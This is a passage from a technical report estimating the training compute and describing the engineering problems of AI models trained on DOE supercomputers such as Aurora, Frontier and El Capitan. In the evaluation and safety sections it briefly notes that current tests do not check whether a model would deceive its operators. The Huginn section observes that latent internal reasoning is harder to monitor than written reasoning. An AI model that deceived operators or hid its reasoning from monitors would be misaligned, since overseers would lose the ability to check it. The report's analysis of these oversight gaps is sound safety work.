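| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 64 | 2 trillion | Finished | 8.4 × 10^22 | 1,200 |
| 2B, Megatron-DeepSpeed | 256 | 7.77 trillion | Finished | 9.3 × 10^22 | 1,100 |
| 2B, torchtitan | 256 | 4.67 trillion | Finished | 5.6 × 10^22 | 1,800 |
| 20B | 512 | 605 billion | 13% of planned tokens | 7.3 × 10^22 | 1,400 |
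| 20B | 256 | 159 billion | 3% of planned tokens | 1.9 × 10^22 | 5,200 |
| 80B | 512 | Under 1 billion | Failed at step 14 | Under 10^21 | Over 100,000 |

The two best-known runs each used about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, counting the 2-billion-parameter model's run up to the point in 2025 when it passed 7 trillion tokens. Meta used about 450 times as much to train Llama 3.1-405B. All the runs in the table together used about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of frontier scale.

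The current plans would not reach the threshold even if completed. A 20-billion-parameter model trained on its full 4.67 trillion tokens would use 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/180 of the threshold. Even a 400-billion-parameter model, the largest size listed on the INCITE page, would use only about one-ninth of the threshold on the same amount of text.

The models' quality is hard to judge. Foreman reports a final loss of 2.03 for the 2-billion-parameter model, against 2.44 so far for the 20-billion-parameter ones (loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better). This doesn't show that the small model is better, because its loss dropped each time the team changed the mix of text, and it finished training on mathematics and code, which are more predictable than ordinary prose. The engineers also track scores on four standard tests of common sense and school-level science.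 These can show whether a model is learning, but they provide little evidence of its value to a working scientist.

Argonne has made some fine-tuned versions available. In September 2025, its inference service, which runs models for researchers, offered about 30 models, including four AuroraGPT models. Most of the others came from companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba. Only Argonne staff and users of its computing facility had access. ExecutiveGov reported in May 2026 that AuroraGPT was still available there. An account named Stevens also posted a fine-tuned model, *AuroraGPT-O2-FRG*, on the public model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently in early 2025. Judging only by its name, the account may belong to Rick Stevens, who leads the project.

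### What went wrong on the way

The easiest way to use more nodes is to put a copy of the model on each processor and give each copy different text. Every added copy makes the batch larger. Up to the critical batch size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of training steps. Beyond it, the extra text brings little benefit and training becomes unstable. INCITE favours jobs that use at least a fifth of the machine, about 2,000 nodes, and Foreman says this pushes the batch past the critical size. The AuroraGPT runs used 64 to 520 nodes.

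This problem should be less severe for a bigger model, since engineers would have to spread each copy over many processors and the same nodes would then hold fewer copies. But when Argonne tried three optimisers (the formulas that decide how to adjust the parameters after each batch) on the 80-billion-parameter model, the numbers overflowed with all three, at steps 5, 9 and 14. The last attempt alone used about 6,100 node-hours. Because all three failed in a similar way, Foreman blames 16-bit arithmetic at this model's size rather than badly chosen settings. He suggests raising the learning rate more slowly and capping the size of each adjustment. In June, Foreman and colleagues had listed as an open question whether the optimisers or the arithmetic were at fault.

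Another fault, harder to notice, was that the program kept its main copy of the parameters in a 16-bit format, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. One group of parameters starts at exactly 1, and each step's update to them was about 0.000016, so rounding erased every update. These parameters did not change between step 100 and step 17,400. The loss curve looked reasonable throughout, but the model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, stayed at about 27%, close to guessing. After the team switched the main copy to 32-bit numbers, a 20-billion-parameter model's score rose from 27% to 44% within 800 steps. An experienced group at a company might have caught the bug sooner, though anyone who relies on the loss curve could miss it.

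Bad nodes also killed at least five production jobs within two weeks. Since the nodes work in lockstep, one failure stops the whole run, and sometimes the program hangs. On May 23, 2026, a job stopped after step 37 without an error message. A watchdog program waited 30 minutes, killed the job, replaced one node on a guess and restarted it. The second attempt had reached step 296 when the job's time slot ended. The team now requests spare nodes, for example 522 for a run that needs 512.

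Engineers limit the damage from such failures by saving checkpoints, from which a run can resume. A checkpoint of the 20-billion-parameter model is 232 gigabytes, and writing it stopped training for about 24 seconds. Writing it in the background reduced the pause to 5.4 seconds, but a first version competed with training for the network and crashed the whole job.

Allen and colleagues say that Aurora's failure rates are in line with those of other recent AI training clusters. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026), a paper on benchmarking nearly the whole machine, treats occasional failures as unavoidable when so many components work at once. Meta had 419 failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta's software recovered from 99% of them automatically, whereas Argonne was still building and testing its equivalent in mid-2026.

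### Intel's Mula models

Intel has also trained language models on Aurora, with its own software. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) describe five models named Mula in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*. They count the machine in GPU tiles, which the software treats as separate processors. Each GPU has two tiles, so a node has 12 and the whole machine has 127,488.

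The main result is Mula-7B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active. Intel trained it on 4 trillion tokens using 3,072 tiles, or 256 nodes. Intel also trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters, all active, on the same text. Each run took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the compute used to train AuroraGPT-7B.

Vooturi and colleagues compare both with OLMoE, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with the same design as Mula-7B-A1B:

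| Test | Mula-1B | Mula-7B-A1B | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 70.2 | 75.4 | 76.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 67.7 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25.9 | 47.3 | 50.5 |
| Average of nine tests | 60.3 | 67.0 | 68.5 |

Mula-7B-A1B scores close to OLMoE, although OLMoE was trained on 1.3 passes through the dataset and Mula on only one. Their scores also rose similarly during training. These results are good evidence that training software on Aurora can work correctly over trillions of tokens, which a loss curve alone would not have established. The smaller Mula model's MMLU score is near chance, so the mixture-of-experts design achieved much more with the same compute.

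The scores are low by current standards, as expected for such small models. Intel was reproducing a 2024 model to test its software.

The largest model, Mula-220B-A10B, has 220 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. Intel trained it on only 100 billion tokens:

6 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about a fifth of the compute used to train Mula-7B-A1B, although this model has 32 times as many parameters. Frontier-scale training uses nearly 17,000 times as much compute.

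### Scaling efficiency and utilisation

Vooturi and colleagues then ran Mula-220B-A10B on between 384 and 12,288 tiles, the latter just under a tenth of the machine. They report a scaling efficiency of about 90%, which means that 32 times as many tiles process about 29 times as much text per second.

Scaling efficiency compares the speed per tile of a large run with that of a smaller one. Estimating how long a training run would take requires the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the tiles reach, which Vooturi and colleagues do not give. If the 384 tiles ran at 40% of peak, the 12,288 tiles ran at 36%. If the 384 tiles ran at 10%, the 12,288 ran at 9%, and training would take four times as long with the same scaling efficiency.

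Slow code can improve scaling efficiency. Tiles alternate between calculating and exchanging data, so when calculation takes longer, the exchanges take up a smaller share of the time. Intel's custom routines made the 220-billion-parameter model train 1.51 times as fast, so the standard code was wasting at least a third of the available speed. The batch in the scaling test also grew with the number of tiles, which helps keep them busy, but a real run can enlarge its batch only so far before passing the critical batch size.

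Other work on Aurora gives a rough idea of the utilisation one might expect:

- **The 2024 plan.** Foster's slides assume 40% of the speed that Argonne had measured for multiplying matrices, which was 180 trillion operations per second per tile. The peak is 229 trillion, going by the figure for a whole GPU in Hatanpää and colleagues' *AERIS* (2025), so the assumption comes to about 31% utilisation.
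- **A small test.** Foreman measured 7,245 tokens per second per tile for the 2-billion-parameter model on two nodes of Sunspot, a test system for Aurora. The 6ND formula turns this into about 38%. The true figure is probably lower, because many of this model's parameters sit in a table of word pieces that the program mostly just looks up.
- **A weather model.** AERIS, a forecasting model, reached 10.21 × 10^18 FLOP per second on 120,960 tiles, about 37% of their peak.

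Utilisation of 30 to 40% therefore looks possible on Aurora. But only one of these figures was measured on most of the machine, and it comes from a weather model. A large language model with many experts would exchange data in a much less regular pattern.

A short run also does not show whether a long one would finish. At 20% utilisation, 3,072 tiles could have trained Mula-220B-A10B on its 100 billion tokens in about 12 hours. Few nodes fail in that time, and some instabilities appear only much later. In one of Argonne's 2-billion-parameter runs, training with an optimiser called Muon went wrong after about 1.1 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as Mula-220B-A10B was trained on. Foreman and colleagues report that GLM-130B, a Chinese model from 2022, had sudden jumps in loss that became more frequent as training went on.

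Intel prepared for long runs. Its software alternates between two checkpoints, so that a crash while saving one leaves the other intact, and it replaces nodes that fail or start to produce invalid numbers. Intel used this software to train Mula-7B-A1B on 4 trillion tokens. That model is small, however, and Intel has trained a large model only briefly. A frontier-scale run would have to train a large model for a long time, on many more tiles.

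### Evaluation and safety

AuroraGPT's evaluation work may turn out to be more useful than its models, since it applies equally to models from companies. *EAIRA* (2025) sets out the method that Argonne developed for judging AI models as research assistants. It combines four techniques:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** One set has 4,425 questions on astronomy, which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from 885 review articles. People checked 200 of them.
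- **Open-ended problems.** SciCode has 80 programming problems from several sciences, divided into 338 smaller ones. Automatic tests check the model's code.
- **Lab-style experiments.** Researchers take a model through a real problem, either unsolved or recently solved, from searching the literature to forming and testing a hypothesis.
- **Field-style experiments.** The evaluators study how many scientists use models in their own work, and look for patterns in what succeeds and fails.

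The first two are cheap and easy to repeat, but they go out of date quickly. Thakur said in September 2025 that models had probably already reached the ceiling of the astronomy test. The other two come much closer to showing whether a model helps scientists, but they take up experts' time and are difficult to reproduce. In February 2025, scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying out models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems.

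Thakur lists three public test suites for safety. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. DecodingTrust and TrustLLM cover trustworthiness more broadly, including toxic language, bias, privacy and resistance to misleading prompts. He does not report AuroraGPT's scores on any of them.

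Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluation and Safety* describes plans for better tests covering cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and for filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

These tests still leave large gaps. WMDP measures a model's knowledge, and a high score does not show that the model could guide a novice through the practical steps of making a weapon. It also has no section on nuclear weapons, an odd gap for a DOE laboratory to leave unfilled. None of the three suites was designed to test whether a model would deceive its operators or act autonomously against their intentions, though the 2024 Department of Energy AI Act would have required DOE to test for both. Thakur describes a data pipeline that removes duplicates and gives priority to trusted sources, but he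 mentions no step that removes dangerous biology or chemistry from the 100 million papers. Neither he nor Argonne's safety page specifies a test result that would lead the project to stop training a model or withhold its weights.

Rules for halting or withholding a model hardly matter at 2 or 7 billion parameters, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can already get far more capable open-weight ones. They would matter a good deal if Argonne trained a model at the top of its planned range on a large collection of biology papers, and the project would need them in place before the run began.

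## Foundation models trained on Frontier and El Capitan

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and El Capitan, at Livermore, both use AMD processors. Researchers have published far more about AI on Frontier, where outside scientists can apply for time, than on El Capitan. In most of the Frontier work, they used short runs to measure how fast a large model would train, built scientific models for fields such as climate and materials, or further trained Meta's existing language models. A few teams have also trained small language models from scratch.

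Frontier has 9,472 nodes with four AMD MI250X cards each, according to *When Does Global Attention Help?* (2025), a study of AI models of molecules and materials. Each card contains two chips that software treats as separate GPUs, for a total of about 76,000 GPUs. All GPU figures below count chips rather than cards.

### How to split a trillion-parameter model

*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) describes how to train models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters on Frontier. The trillion-parameter configuration is a good example of how engineers divide a model that is too big for one processor.

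Training takes at least 14 bytes of memory per parameter. The parameter itself takes 6 bytes, because the program keeps both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy. Another 4 bytes hold the latest adjustment to it, and 4 more hold the optimiser's running record of past adjustments. A trillion parameters therefore need 14 terabytes, and a Frontier processor has 64 gigabytes. About 220 processors would be full before the model had read any text. Dash and colleagues combined three ways of dividing the work:

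- **Tensor parallelism** splits each layer of the model. Eight processors each calculate part of a layer's output and then combine their parts before the next layer can start. They have to do this at every layer, so all eight sit in one node, where connections are fastest. Two processors on the same card can exchange 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, against 25 for processors in different nodes.
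- **Pipeline parallelism** splits the stack of layers. The model has 128 layers, which the team divided into 64 stages of two layers, with one group of eight processors for each stage. Text moves through the stages in small pieces, as on an assembly line.
- **Data parallelism** adds more copies of the model. One copy occupies 8 × 64 = 512 processors. The team ran up to six copies on 3,072 processors, gave each copy different text, and had the copies average their adjustments after every batch so that they stayed identical.

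Some pipeline stages are idle at the start and end of each batch, the last ones while they wait for work to arrive and the first ones after they have finished. With p stages and m pieces of text, the idle time is about (p − 1)/m of the working time. Dash and colleagues fed 1,600 pieces through 64 stages, so the idle time was about 63/1,600, or 4%. With 64 pieces, it would have been 98%, and each batch would have taken nearly twice as long.

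This makes it hard to use the whole machine. Frontier could hold 148 copies of the model. If each still processed 1,600 passages per batch, a batch would contain about 485 million tokens. The largest batch Dash and colleagues knew of being used to train an open language model was 16 million tokens, and they warn that training may diverge with very large batches. But keeping the batch at 16 million tokens would leave each copy just over 50 passages for its 64 stages, and the processors would be idle more than half the time. Argonne's engineers ran into the same conflict on Aurora. Better methods for training with large batches would help, as would arrangements with fewer stages.

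### Speed tests

Dash and colleagues measured 38.4% of peak speed for the 22-billion-parameter model, 36.1% for 175 billion and 32.0% for 1 trillion. They say they were not trying to train any of these models to completion. The trillion-parameter model ran for only ten steps, or about 33 million tokens. Like Argonne's trillion-parameter test on Aurora, that run showed only that a model of this size fits and runs.

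A team led from the University of Maryland later tested AxoNN, a program that splits each layer along three dimensions and also uses data parallelism. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania et al., 2025) reports 1.381 × 10^18 FLOP per second for a 320-billion-parameter model on 32,768 Frontier processors (43% of the machine), which is 22% of those processors' peak. The AxoNN result is more useful for planning a very large run than the Aurora test by Vooturi and colleagues because it includes utilisation.

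Utilisation also fell on Nvidia hardware. AxoNN reached 49% of peak on 4,096 Nvidia A100s but only 23% on 6,144 of the newer H100s, which calculate much faster and so spend more time waiting for data. Singh and colleagues also list MegaScale, a production training system from the Chinese company ByteDance, at 55% on 12,288 A100s. The models and chips differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that an experienced company team could get considerably more computation from the same number of processors than researchers with a limited allocation.

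The Maryland team also used Frontier to fine-tune a 405-billion-parameter language model in a study of memorisation. They found that sufficiently large models can memorise passages after seeing them once, and tested a way to prevent it. DOE wants to train models on data that companies lack, and if some of that data is confidential, anyone who downloads the model might be able to extract it.

### Climate and materials models

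ORBIT is the largest scientific model in this group, with up to 113 billion parameters. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained it on the output of ten conventional climate simulations. Each of the 1.2 million training examples is a set of global maps of up to 91 variables, such as temperature and humidity at different heights. The model learns to predict how the maps will change.

The team trained four sizes of the model for 2.5 passes through the data. For the largest, one pass takes 0.8 hours on 49,152 processors at 6.84 × 10^17 FLOP per second:

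6.84 × 10^17 × 0.8 × 3,600 × 2.5 ≈ 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP

Frontier-scale training takes about 20,000 times as much. The speed is only about 7% of peak, well below what the language models reached.

The published forecasts come from a much smaller version of ORBIT with 115 million parameters. It was about as accurate as the leading weather models one day ahead and more accurate at longer range. At 14 days, it was up to 52% better than a standard physics-based forecast. These results don't show whether the 113-billion-parameter version forecasts better, though some indirect evidence suggests that size helps. After pretraining, the 10-billion-parameter version needed 32,800 examples of real weather to reach a given accuracy, while the smallest version needed about 76,000.

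The same problem affects ORBIT-2, a model that turns coarse climate maps into detailed ones. In *ORBIT-2*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran a 10-billion-parameter version on 32,768 processors at 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 29% of peak. But they report accuracy against observations only for versions with 9.5 million and 126 million parameters. The larger of these reduced the typical error in daily minimum temperature from 3.8 degrees to 0.5, so the 10-billion-parameter version would have little room to improve on that task.

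HydraGNN, the newest large project in materials science, predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. Lupo Pasini, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data*, trained it on 16 public datasets with 467 million distinct structures. The datasets come from different approximations to quantum mechanics and are not fully consistent with one another. The model therefore has a shared core and 16 output sections, one for each dataset, and a small additional network weights their predictions for a new material.

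Lupo Pasini and colleagues used 2,048 nodes, more than a fifth of Frontier, but much of the work went into comparing six model designs. The core of the winning design has two blocks, each 337 channels wide, whereas Dash and colleagues' trillion-parameter model has 128 layers, each 25,600 wide. The small size is an advantage because the model is meant to replace slow physics calculations. HydraGNN screened 1.1 billion structures in about 50 seconds on nearly all of Frontier.

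Many scientific models are smaller still. *Learning the Entropic Relaxation* (November 2026) describes models that imitate a detailed simulation on a coarser grid. Each training run used a single Frontier node. For this kind of work, Frontier is useful mainly because scientists can run many experiments at once.

### Language models from scratch

Outside developers were training general language models at Oak Ridge before Frontier was in wide use. *RedPajama* (2024) describes the RedPajama-INCITE models, which were trained on Summit, Frontier's predecessor. The larger model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Summit's processors were already old for AI, and the developers had to use a less stable 16-bit number format and a lower learning rate, which may have made the models worse.

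Oak Ridge researchers trained FORGE, a set of open language models for science, on Frontier and presented it in 2023. Singh and colleagues list a 1.44-billion-parameter version trained on 2,048 processors at roughly 28 or 29% of their peak speed. At that rate, a day of training uses about 10^22 FLOP.

The largest of these runs produced Huginn, a general language model that researchers from Maryland, Livermore and a German institute trained mostly in December 2024. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, gave it only 3.5 billion parameters but had it pass each token through the same block of layers repeatedly, 32 times on average. Each token therefore costs about as much compute as in an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. The usual formula gives:

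6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (7.95 × 10^11) ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The hardware figures agree reasonably well. At the speeds Geiping and colleagues measured, training on 795 billion tokens with 4,096 processors would take about eight days and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more compute than any single AuroraGPT run used, but only about 1/650 of frontier scale.

The first two attempts failed. In one, the model began representing every token the same way and stopped learning. In the other, it learned to ignore the result of its previous pass, so the repeated passes achieved nothing. After the team changed the model's design and cut the learning rate, the third attempt ran for 750 billion tokens without serious trouble. Moving from one node to 512 roughly halved the speed per processor, even with communication code the team wrote to work around a fault in AMD's networking.

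The team trained on Frontier in 21 segments of up to 12 hours, whenever time was available. Partly because of this schedule, they kept the learning rate constant. The usual method of lowering it gradually requires knowing in advance when training will end. They had enough compute for one large run and could not test different mixes of training text. The resulting model was roughly comparable to the Allen Institute's first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and well behind its successors.

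Huginn's design is also relevant to safety. Companies monitor many reasoning models by reading the steps they write out, but Huginn can do more of its reasoning in internal numbers, which people cannot simply read. The danger is negligible at Huginn's size, though a much stronger model of the same design would be harder to monitor.

### Further training of Meta's models

Starting from a good model takes much less compute than training one from scratch. AstroMLab, an international group that includes researchers from Oak Ridge and Argonne, further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models on astronomy papers. De Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*, trained the 8-billion-parameter version for two passes over 3.3 billion tokens of papers, textbooks and Wikipedia articles, then six passes over 2 billion tokens of questions, answers and instructions. The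 training totaled 18.6 billion tokens and about 8.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

The team used 184 nodes, and Frontier limits jobs of that size to 12 hours. With so many processors, each step consumed about 36 million tokens, so the first stage took only about 180 steps. De Haan and colleagues raised the learning rate as far as they could without training breaking down, but still could not get the loss as low as they wanted. They hoped to use fewer processors for longer next time. Judging by the token counts, the processors ran at only about 3% of peak speed in the first stage.

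The next model, AstroSage-70B, was much more efficient. De Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025, *AstroMLab 4*) trained it on 2,048 processors at about 26% of peak, using tensor parallelism of 8, pipeline parallelism of 8 and 32 copies of the model. The two stages took 211,000 processor-hours. If the processors kept up that speed throughout, the total was 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. This is probably too high, because it implies that the model read over 70 billion tokens in the first stage, whereas 2.5 passes through the earlier astronomy collection would come to about 8 billion. The team added ordinary web text to keep the model from forgetting general knowledge, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

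AstroSage-70B scored 89.0% on a cleaned version of the astronomy test that Argonne also uses, against 82.5% for Meta's own model. That matches GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released months later. However, the questions mostly test recall, and letting models reason before answering rarely improved their scores. Nearly all the strongest models score between 86 and 90%, so the test is of little use for ranking them. The result is good evidence that a modest amount of further training can add specialised knowledge, but not that AstroSage could match those models at research.

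Most of AstroSage's general ability comes from Meta's Llama. If Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama on as much text as its largest model, the training took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and AstroMLab added at most 0.6% to that. By training an existing model further, a laboratory could release a far more capable model than any it has trained from scratch, but it would have to check what its own training had changed. AstroMLab started from a version of Llama that Meta had not yet trained to respond to users, and later restored some of that behaviour by averaging in Meta's finished model at a weight of 15%.

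### Estimated compute

| Model | Type of run | Data processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trillion-parameter test | Speed test | 33 million tokens | 2 × 10^20 | 500,000 |
| AstroSage-8B | Further training | 18.6 billion tokens | 8.9 × 10^20 | 110,000 |
| ORBIT, 113 billion parameters | Climate model | 3 million sets of maps | 4.9 × 10^21 | 20,000 |
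| AstroSage-70B | Further training | Astronomy papers, web text and instructions | Up to 3.8 × 10^22 | 2,600 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B (on Summit) | Language model from scratch | 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 | 2,400 |
| Huginn | Language model from scratch | 795 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 | 650 |

For FORGE, ORBIT-2 and HydraGNN, an estimate would require the length of the training runs as well as their speed.

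These totals are low mainly because each team had a small share of the machine. Training Huginn used about 5% of Frontier's nodes for a little over a week. Except for ORBIT, the runs that used a third or more of the machine were speed tests. Even ORBIT's largest version needed only about two hours at full scale to finish training.

### El Capitan and Tuolumne

The best-documented AI project on El Capitan produced training data for OpenFold3, a model that others were building. OpenFold3 is an open-source alternative to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Such models need far more examples than experiments have supplied, so developers train them on millions of structures predicted by an existing model, a process called distillation. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) wants models like these for biodefence, particularly to develop antibodies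 quickly against new threats. According to LLNL, AlphaFold's terms forbid using it for distillation, so the laboratory needed an open model.

Staff at Livermore and AMD wrote a program called ElMerFold for this purpose. Running on El Capitan and Tuolumne, it predicted more than 41 million protein structures, 17 times as fast as the original software. A preview of OpenFold3 came out in October 2025. SynBioBeta's *OpenFold Consortium Unveils Preview OpenFold3* (2025) lists over 300,000 public structures and more than 13 million synthetic ones as the model's training data, so at most about a third of Livermore's output went into that release.

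Predicting protein structures is inference, which is much easier to spread over a large machine than training because each processor can work on its own proteins without waiting for the others. ElMerFold is therefore good evidence that El Capitan can run AI software at scale, but weak evidence that it could train a large language model, because that training requires tens of thousands of processors to exchange results at every step.

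The team did this work while El Capitan was open for unclassified science, before the laboratory dedicated it to national security (LLNL, 2025). The open project helped later classified work by exposing hardware bottlenecks and leading to fixes in memory management and data movement that benefit all of NNSA's users. Future improvements to El Capitan may not reach open projects, which are limited to Tuolumne.

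Researchers using Frontier publish token counts, processor-hours and even their failed attempts, so outsiders can estimate the compute used for the models above. If NNSA trained a language model on El Capitan's classified network, however, outsiders might never learn how large it was, what data it was trained on, or that it existed. This secrecy may be justified, since details of a model trained on weapons data could themselves be dangerous. But outside researchers could not check the laboratory's safety testing and would have to rely on people inside the government to do so.

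### Scientific models and risk

ORBIT has more parameters than AstroSage-70B, but it can only turn maps of the atmosphere into other maps. It cannot write computer code, follow instructions or deceive anyone, all of which a small language model can attempt, though often badly. Training ORBIT for longer would improve its maps but not give it these abilities.

Safety rules mostly address general-purpose models because models with broad abilities can be misused in many ways. Compute roughly tracks this risk among language models trained in similar ways, since more compute usually makes a model better at many tasks, but it is a poor way to compare a language model with a climate model. If Oak Ridge trained a version of ORBIT with 10^26 FLOP, the main risks would still be wrong forecasts and wasted money, and scientists already know how to test forecasts.

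Biological models are an exception, because a narrow ability can be dangerous by itself. In May 2026 Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released open models that design proteins to attach to a chosen target, and some of the designs worked in laboratory experiments. Many drugs and many toxins work by attaching to a target in this way. A model could help someone design a more harmful protein even if it could not hold a conversation and was trained with far less compute than a frontier language model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, therefore set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

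Some protein models are more worrying than others. OpenFold3 predicts the shape of a protein that someone has already specified, which gives less direct help with causing harm than a model that designs new proteins. With either kind of model, the user still has to know what to ask for, make the protein, and get it to work outside a computer. These obstacles probably stop most people who want to cause harm.

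General-purpose models could lower the first obstacle. An AI agent might choose the target, run the protein model and interpret the results for someone with little training in biology. The Genesis Mission's platform is supposed to combine AI agents with specialised scientific models, so DOE would need to test them together, even if each had looked safe when tested alone.

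## How much training compute the laboratories' machines could supply

A whole machine running for months could do far more than Huginn's developers did with a twentieth of Frontier in just over a week. The time a run would need is:

days = C ÷ (processors × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

C is the training compute, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Each of Frontier's roughly 76,000 chips peaks at about 1.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation, a run at the American legal threshold would take:

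10^26 ÷ (75,776 × 1.915 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 86,400) ≈ 228 days

DOE could in principle train a frontier-scale model on Frontier, a machine it has had for years, if Frontier ran nothing else for seven and a half months and never broke down. Newer machines would need less time.

### The machines in December 2026

The most relevant speed here is a machine's dense 16-bit peak, the maximum rate at which it can multiply 16-bit numbers without skipping any. The table gives this peak in exaFLOP per second (10^18 FLOP per second), calculated from the number of processors and manufacturers' or researchers' figures for each processor.

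| Machine | Laboratory | Processors | Dense 16-bit peak | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 75,776 AMD MI250X chips | 14.5 | Running, open science |
| Aurora | Argonne | 127,488 Intel GPU tiles | 29 | Running, open science |
| El Capitan | Livermore (NNSA) | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44 | Running, classified |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X, perhaps 4,000 | Perhaps 10 | Running since November |
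| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25 | Late, apparently not yet running |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin | 400 | Planned, no public date |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number unpublished | Unknown | Original target was late 2026 |
| Mission | Los Alamos (NNSA) | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number unpublished | Unknown | Planned for late 2027, classified |
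| Vision | Los Alamos (NNSA) | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number unpublished | Unknown | Planned for 2027 or 2028, unclassified |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X, number unpublished | Unknown | Delivery planned for 2028 |

The machines would rank differently in 64-bit arithmetic, which the TOP500 ranking uses. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives 64-bit peaks of about 2.7 exaFLOP per second for El Capitan, 2.1 for Frontier and 2.0 for Aurora. In 16-bit arithmetic, Aurora is twice as fast as Frontier. ADMIN's *Aurora Exascale Supercomputer Officially Deployed for Research* gives Aurora's processor count as 63,744, counting whole GPUs rather than tiles.

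Lux is the newest machine in operation. It is the first of two that AMD is developing in a $1 billion deal with DOE (Discovery is the other), and it entered the November 2026 TOP500 at number 14 (Roach 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). That rank suggests Lux has roughly 4,000 processors, the number it would need to match the score of around 200 petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP) that machines near 14th place achieved a year earlier. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. At 40% utilisation, a machine of that size would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

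Equinox is behind schedule. DOE planned to have it in the first half of 2026 (Marshall, 2025, *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*). In May 2026, NVIDIA, which supplies its chips, described it as "being stood up now" in *Powering the Next American Century*. But Argonne National Laboratory's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* puts both Equinox and Solstice in the planning stages, and *Genesis Mission*, an undated page from ALCF, the Argonne facility that runs Aurora, describes them as still in early development. The best evidence that Equinox was not running by late November is indirect. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) calls Oak Ridge's Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, and Argonne would very likely have announced it if Equinox had gone live earlier.

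Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build the two Los Alamos machines, Mission and Vision, and NNSA (2026) expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Mission will run classified applications, and Vision will succeed a system for unclassified research, according to NVIDIA. Without processor counts, outsiders cannot tell how quickly either machine could train a large model.

### What 2,200 "AI exaflops" means

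When DOE and its partners announced Equinox and Solstice in October 2025, both were to use Blackwell chips, and Nvidia advertised a combined 2,200 exaflops of AI performance. That is about 800 times El Capitan's 64-bit peak. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* identifies the figure as 4-bit arithmetic. It corresponds to 110,000 chips at 20 petaFLOP per second each, and most of it disappears in the conversion to dense 16-bit speed:

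| Type of arithmetic | One Blackwell chip (petaFLOP per second) | Both machines (exaFLOP per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit, sparse (the advertised figure) | 20 | 2,200 |
| 4-bit, dense | 10 | 1,100 |
| 8-bit, dense | 5 | 550 |
| 16-bit, dense | 2.5 | 275 |
| 16-bit, dense, at 40% utilisation | 1 | 110 |

The sparse figure assumes that half of the numbers in every small group are zero, so the chip can skip them. Engineers can sometimes prune a finished model to fit this pattern, but they rarely train a large model that way. Each doubling of precision halves the speed again, so a training run in 16-bit arithmetic would get about a twentieth of the advertised performance.

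Some developers use lower precision. DeepSeek, for example, performed most of the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit numbers. A laboratory that did the same on Blackwell chips would double their peak speed but probably not halve its training time, because some steps still need higher precision and the connections between chips would be no faster. Utilisation could fall, as it did by half when Singh and colleagues moved to faster Nvidia chips. Argonne's team had serious trouble with 16-bit numbers on Aurora, so it might also prefer not to start with 8-bit ones.

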